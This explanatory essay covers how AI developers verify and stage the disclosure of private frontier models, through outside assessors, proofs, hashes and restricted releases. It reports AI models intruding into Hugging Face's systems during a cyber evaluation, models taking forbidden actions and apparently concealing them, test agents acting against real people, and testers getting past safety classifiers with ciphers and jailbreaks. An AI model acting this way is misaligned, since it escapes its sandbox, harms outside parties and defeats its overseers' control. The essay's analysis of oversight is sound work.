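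| 16 July | Nobody has made the connection | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 20 July | Staff investigating an alert from the day before make the connection | No change |
| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | The largest planned training run remains on hold | OpenAI publishes its full report |

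Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. OpenAI said that the leaders who handled the July repairs did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was, but conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared within days of the intrusion, before the company knew whose model was responsible or whether customer data was affected. OpenAI also went public quickly, a day after it understood what had happened. Most of the delay came before that, in the nearly eight weeks when different people at OpenAI each had part of the evidence.

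OpenAI's first disclosure gave little detail. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable pre-release model", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Other AI executives soon demanded more information. At a press event on 23 July, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the company was still investigating, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to a second Fortune article (2026). OpenAI's August report described the pre-release model as an internal research model that had driven most of the activity.

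OpenAI published its full report five weeks after its first disclosure, on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. EU rules may not cover a model that stays inside the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If the model had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard about the incident.

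### The staff who had warned executives

A month later, a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The workers said the company added no security measures, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

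OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its security faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation.

The two workers are anonymous, but the reporters saw the emails, and OpenAI's findings support the concern. The company had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the incident. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

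OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

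AISI had similar trouble when it gave agents internet access for a hacking test. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that it resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

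Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four incidents, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident happened in January, but nobody at the company noticed it until August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR.

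## Who could check the developer's claims without the system becoming public?

Anthropic noticed one of its four incidents only while gathering records for METR, so preparing records for an outside reviewer can expose a problem before the reviewer reads them. The public can't see those records, or try the system while it is private.

To back up its claims, a developer can let a few outsiders test the system in confidence. It can also publish outputs that anyone can check, such as mathematical proofs, or publish a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a result now and reveal the result later. Proofs and hashes require very little trust, but neither can show that a system is safe.

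| Route | What it can establish | Access outsiders need | Whom or what the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential testing | Abilities, failure rates, quality of safeguards | The system, and ideally records and staff | The testers, and the developer's choice of what to show them |
| Checkable outputs | That a particular output is correct | None | The checking software, and whoever reads the formal statement |
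| Hash | That someone had a particular file by a certain date | None | The hash function, and the site that dates the post |

### From queries to staff interviews

Suppose a developer claims it would catch its system trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Someone who can only send the system questions and read the answers will learn a little about whether the system could do this, and almost nothing about whether the developer would notice.

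Access to the safeguards themselves is more useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The government testers got past them with requests disguised in cipher and with universal jailbreaks, prompts that unlock almost any forbidden answer. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

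Internal documents could show whether the monitoring covers every machine the system can reach. Staff can tell a reviewer things that no document records, such as that nobody reads the alerts at weekends. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered questions in writing and in conversation. David Rein of METR later spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

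Charnock and colleagues list several questions about a private system that outsiders cannot answer, including how long it works without a person steering it and what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. One reason they give is that if a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel forced to do the same.

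Under this arrangement the public gets a conclusion without most of the evidence, but the conclusion can still be important. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. Outsiders need that figure more than any other to estimate how quickly a private system is pulling ahead. The assessment alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

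### Testers on the developer's terms

All of this access was voluntary. The developer decides who tests the system, what they may examine and when they may publish. It can choose a tester who is unlikely to look where the problems are, and even an honest tester can report only on what it saw.

OpenAI's recent programme shows how much outside checks depend on the terms set for assessors. On 12 September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication. The programme began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors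 as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with staff.

The scopes are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own alignment tests to learn how well those tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That would be valuable to know, but it would not show whether OpenAI's security is adequate or how fast its research is progressing.

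Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches its assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise concerns with them privately.

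OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI will also remove confidential information from the assessors' reports before publication. A company has good reasons for such limits, since its message archive is full of trade secrets and private remarks. But they would have hindered an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, because an assessor would have had to contact several employees to piece the evidence together.

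Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and the investigations worthwhile, and credits OpenAI for starting the programme voluntarily. He also thinks it plainly falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Assessors in the pilot can establish more than they could through queries alone, but less than the phrase "employee-like access" suggests.

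A confidential review can also become a reason to withhold the underlying evidence. On 10 August the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Altman with questions about the July incidents and asked for the logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later without the logs and pointed him to several published accounts, including the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. The two groups may well have described the logs accurately, but Casar could not check this without seeing the logs himself, and he called the response insufficient.

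### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, including METR's main technical contact at the company.

That contact was Tomek Korbak. He and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the third person fired, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT department had not acted on her request to remove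 it. Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to a news site and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed what the three allegedly did.

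The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. A rule about sensitive information also limits what an employee may tell an evaluator, so Korbak could have broken such a rule while doing his job. Outsiders can't judge whether he did, or whether the rule was reasonable, because they haven't seen the messages. The worst fear in the letter did not come true, since METR was among the four assessors in November, but the restrictions on staff conversations are closer to what the letter warned about. An employee who has watched METR's contact leave, for reasons the company won't specify, may well tell the next assessor less.

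### When governments do the testing

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and it may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. It still needs the developer's permission to see the system, unless a law grants it access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US government in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had partnerships with it since 2024.

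One government can also hinder another's testing. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models.

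*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director requested a US review before testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The American official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it.

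On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. But for one model, the best-known government tester outside the United States had no access before release, and neither the institute nor the public could do anything about it.

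The public may not learn much from American tests either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that it became unclear whether CAISI could still publish its findings after an executive order gave a new group work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that the framework for the government's own pre-release reviews is unpublished and that only the participating companies know the details. A government that tests in secret may be well informed about a private system, but its citizens have to trust the government as well as the developer.

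### Proofs from systems nobody can use

A mathematical proof can be checked without a trusted tester. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of famous results while keeping strong models private. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* counts the proof among the year's advances. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from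 the two trivial cases.

The Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace results also have versions that a computer can check. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and agreed axioms, so the theorems can be verified even if the developer is secretive or dishonest. Someone still has to read the opening definitions and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

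For a secret project this is an attractive way to demonstrate ability. The company can withhold the model, its weights and its training methods.

A published proof, like a leaked one, does not show how much people helped the system find it. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The checker verifies the argument, but it would accept the same file if a mathematician had supplied the main idea, so the account of who found it rests on Anthropic's word.

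A published proof also doesn't show how often the system fails. Suppose two companies each publish five proofs, but one tried six problems and the other tried 5,000. Their publications look equally impressive, though the first system succeeds 83% of the time and the second 0.1%. Nor can readers tell from a proof how much work it took to find. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

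Checking a system's proofs would reveal even less about its safety, because a system that proves a theorem correctly could still break out of its test environment. The insiders who told Axios that unreleased models had advanced quickly in mathematics also described them as difficult to contain.

Letting outsiders choose the problems would help with the first two gaps. A panel of mathematicians could post 40 new problems and require machine-checked answers within an hour. The number of answers would give a success rate, and a hidden team of people would struggle to produce many proofs in that time. The test would reveal more about the system's ability than publishing a few chosen successes does, which is presumably a reason for the company to avoid it.

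### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

A proof checker can't show where a method came from, which is the subject of the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge and had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) both cover the dispute.

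Both sides can accept the theorem. They disagree about where the idea for the method came from, which affects what the result shows about the system. If the agents found the method unaided, they can do original research at the highest level. If someone pointed them towards it, they carried out a very hard plan that people had conceived, which is an impressive but different ability.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can break down without an outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). The proof shows that they had a powerful approach by November, but it can't show what OpenAI's staff had heard by September.

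An investigator could check the developer's claims against the instructions that OpenAI's staff gave the agents, the agents' logs from the start of the run, and the list of the model's training data, with dates for each. Only OpenAI has these records, so resolving a question about a public proof would require the same confidential access as a safety review.

### Publishing a hash

Scientists have long wanted to claim a discovery without disclosing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for his law that a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it. Publishing a cryptographic hash of a written claim serves the same purpose far more securely.

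A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" produces 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a completely different string, which begins ef537f25. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct two files with the same hash.

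Suppose a developer's private system solves 47 of 50 test tasks on 1 March, and the company wants to prove later that it knew the result that day.

1. It writes a file with the sentence "Our system solved 47 of 50 tasks" and a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and posts the 64 characters somewhere that records the date, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain.
3. On 1 September it publishes the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from March.

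Without the random number, a rival who guessed the wording could hash all 51 possible sentences, from 0 to 50 tasks, and see which one matched.

If the strings match, the company had that exact file by 1 March. The public would know that the disclosure lag was at least six months without relying on the company's memory. But the hash would still match if the file contained a lie. The company could also have posted 51 hashes in March, one for each score, and later revealed only the file it liked. To prevent this, it could keep a numbered public list of all its hashes and promise to reveal the file behind each one. The mathematics would not force it to keep that promise, but a missing file would at least prompt people to ask why.

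A hash is therefore most useful when the contents can be checked once they are revealed. If the file holds a proof, the checker confirms that the proof is correct and the hash confirms its date. If Buckmaster had posted a hash of his draft in the summer, he could now show what he knew and when, but not that OpenAI had seen the draft.

A developer could also give outsiders a hash of its success threshold before it runs a test, so that they could later confirm that the threshold had not changed. This check could fail if the developer found a flaw in the hash function that let it substitute a different threshold, and a company with a secret system far better at mathematics than anyone else would be the most likely to find one. Using two unrelated hash functions makes such a substitution harder.

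### Verifying a test score while the weights stay secret

A developer can use cryptography to prove how its model answered a set of questions without revealing the model's weights. It posts a hash of the weights, runs the model on the questions, and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone verify that the weights behind the hash gave those answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used the technique to certify that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public inputs. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

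Secure hardware is a cheaper way to check a developer's claims. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and they can produce a signed record of which program ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside such an area. This keeps the tester's questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the tester. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a developer with physical possession of the machine may be able to tamper with it.

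The order of events matters in both methods. If the questions are public first, the developer can train its model on them and then truthfully prove that it scored 100%. The developer can rule this out by posting the hash of the model's weights before outsiders write the questions.

Even then, the certificate covers only one test of one model file, and the score can still be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested or the testers fail to draw out its full abilities. The company might also have a stronger model elsewhere. Someone would have to inspect the company in person to find out which model its researchers use every day.

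## How can a system be disclosed in stages?

A developer can end its secrecy gradually by telling a few people first, seeing how they react, and then deciding whether to tell more people or let some of them use the system. At each step the developer learns something it could not learn in private, but it also takes on a new risk, and some steps can't be undone.

### Six stages

| Stage | What the developer learns | New risk | Can the developer reverse it? |
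|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice to a government | Whether officials know of a threat it has missed | Leaks, or officials who restrict or take over the system | No |
| Public notice that the system exists | How rivals, customers and critics react | Rivals speed up, and thieves know where to look | No |
| Published test results | What outside experts think is wrong with the tests | Rivals and attackers learn what is possible | No, though it can correct mistakes |
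| Access for selected users | How the system and its safeguards perform in real work | A partner misuses its access or loses its login details | It can end access, but users keep what they have obtained |
| General access | Rare failures and ways around the safeguards | Misuse by strangers, and rivals training on the system's answers | Same as for selected users, with far more disruption |
| Published weights | What researchers find when they take the system apart | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |

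The developer can't take back the information it releases in the first three stages. It can reverse access more easily while the system runs on its own computers, because it can close accounts or switch the system off. Once it publishes the weights, people can keep copies indefinitely, so a mistake at that stage is the hardest to repair.

Wider access also reveals rarer failures. Selected partners who use a system 100,000 times would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses, while the public, with 100 million uses, would see it about 100 times. A partner trial without failures is therefore weak evidence that a general release will go well.

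Developers can skip stages or take them in another order, and they can stop at any of them.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. The company had trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. On 14 February it announced all four but published the weights of only the smallest.

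| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the published model |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It said it wasn't sure its decision was right, and called the release an experiment.

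Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and considered how soon other groups would publish a model as good. It also shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, stories from the 355-million version scored 6.07, those from the 774-million version 6.72, and those from the largest version 6.91. The last increase was small, which OpenAI took as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own causes. OpenAI's detection software caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company considered the software too unreliable to use alone.

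In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the largest version.

Critics had objected from the start. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, called his blog post about the launch *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, asked OpenAI to publish the model. He argued that people learn to distrust fakes once the tools for making them are common, as they did with edited photographs. The delay also did not stop others from reproducing the model. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its version about eleven weeks later.

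The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because a copy was public for weeks and no widespread abuse followed. The delay probably helped OpenAI practice releasing a model more than it prevented harm.

OpenAI could not have reversed any of these stages, since each consisted of publishing weights. It had to judge each model before releasing it, with evidence from real use only for the smaller ones. This approach works if a larger model's dangers resemble a smaller model's, but fails if the larger model has a new ability that the smaller ones lack.

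### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages by widening access to a single model. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public entirely, which isn't quite right because OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 on the first day. More importantly, he also points out that OpenAI acted out of general caution, while Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger. If Mythos Preview had been publicly available, anyone with a credit card could have used it to find ways into almost all the world's software.

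The public got its first hints of the model from an accidental leak two weeks before Anthropic confirmed it, according to the blog VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for about a month. Such a leak can alert rivals and thieves before the company's planned announcement.

Anthropic made its own announcement on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the model and a programme for using it to secure important software. The test results came out the same day. By then, many partners had had access to the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

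Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain code that much of the internet relies on.

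Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected such abilities to soon reach people less committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first.

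### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, did not require it to hold the model back. A company following the same rules could therefore have put the model on general sale.

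Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as low overall, and the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure. But it had seen models take clearly forbidden actions on rare occasions and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them. Anthropic admitted that mistakes it discovered late in testing could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much.

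A developer that only wanted to advertise its model would have had little reason to include those last findings. Outsiders could criticise them months before most could use a comparable model, which is the main advantage of publishing test results early, but they still couldn't repeat the tests.

### How defenders get time to fix software

Project Glasswing relies on coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software and gives them a deadline for writing a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. The details are published later to protect users, since releasing them immediately would help attackers break into machines without the patch. The deadline stops maintainers from ignoring the report.

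The May progress report from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual terms for disclosing a flaw. The finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If someone reported a flaw on the day of the Mythos announcement, the details would come out around 5 June if the maintainers patched it two weeks later, or on 6 July without a patch.

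On launch day, Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of many unpatched flaws so that it could later prove the descriptions existed by that date. It promised to reveal the descriptions once the flaws were fixed.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The web company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. People checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

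Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Part of the shortfall arose because the 90 days had not yet passed for any flaw reported after the launch. But Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

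In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the count at 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public lists and could not reconcile them with the 421 fixes the company claimed. One list had 70 entries from the standard public catalogue of flaws, while another had 82. VulnCheck suspected careless, AI-assisted record-keeping, though it still considered AI very useful for this work.

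Schneier's complaint about missing details is partly a complaint about coordinated disclosure, which requires silence about unpatched flaws. The mismatched lists are harder to excuse, because they record fixes, which Anthropic can safely make public.

### From 50 partners to the public

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The project had reached 200 organisations, less than 1% of that number.

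In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. The safeguards may have become ready that week, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. But outsiders could hardly tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company had lowered its standard.

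With Fable 5, Anthropic added another kind of stage by releasing some of the model's abilities to the public and withholding others. Classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected partners got the same underlying model without the restrictions on hacking, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

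Testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the US government responded by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the launch. The company could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

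Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The episode is good evidence that a developer can reverse general access quickly. But the suspension took a working product away from customers for nearly three weeks, and restricted Mythos 5, which Project Glasswing's defenders were using. As more businesses depend on a system, its developer will probably be more reluctant to switch it off.

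Anthropic has since made restricted access a normal part of its releases. On 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

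### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing", but days later OpenAI released its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted users, according to the news site Machine Herald (2026).

OpenAI then restricted a whole model family. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the partners were around 20 companies, all approved by the government, and that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected that the process kept its best tools from users, including defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI hoped the preview would show whether its safeguards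 interfered with legitimate work. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported on 8 July that the general release would follow the next day.

Google similarly introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model, but at first only a selection of cyber defenders could use it (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which KIberblick's German news report *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) describes. The programme has more than 650 partners, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, with secure logins and records of their use, and they may not share access. On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu,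 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

| Model | Announced for selected users | Opened to the public | Head start for selected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June, through its successor Fable 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July | 13 days |
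| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November | 13 days |

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises trusted partners a "critical head start". But maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found. At that pace, a defender who found such a flaw on the first day of Carbon's restricted period would patch it the day after the model's public release, and users would still have to install the patch.

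A company can still use thirteen days to test its most exposed systems first, and the developer can use them to fix safeguards that block too much or too little. But that is not enough time for the kind of clean-up Project Glasswing attempted. Google and OpenAI also had less reason to wait, because by then their rivals' models offered similar abilities.

### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

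The idea behind restricted access comes from coordinated disclosure, in which defenders learn of a danger before the public does. The comparison works fairly well for hacking, because a model's hacking ability depends on flaws that people can fix one by one. After maintainers patch a flaw and users install the update, no model can exploit it.

Other abilities don't come with such a list of repairs. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, defenders would need better vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, which could take years. If a model could persuade people to hand over their savings, the only fix would be for people to change their habits. If a model could do AI research as well as the best experts, there would be no obvious group of defenders to warn.

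A developer can add safeguards to its own model and improve them when someone finds a way around them, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. This resembles patching, except that the safeguards don't protect the public from a rival's model or from a stolen copy of the weights run without them.

The deadlines also differ. The finder of a software flaw usually decides when to publish, although someone else may discover the same flaw, whereas the time available for disclosing an ability depends mostly on how quickly rivals catch up. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with about a third as much output.

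OpenAI published that result 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, so a flaw reported on launch day would still have had 10 days left in its 90-day period. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equal, and OpenAI also found that Sol did not produce a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself in its tests. But the result suggests that a restricted stage will be useful for a matter of months, perhaps fewer than the developer expects.

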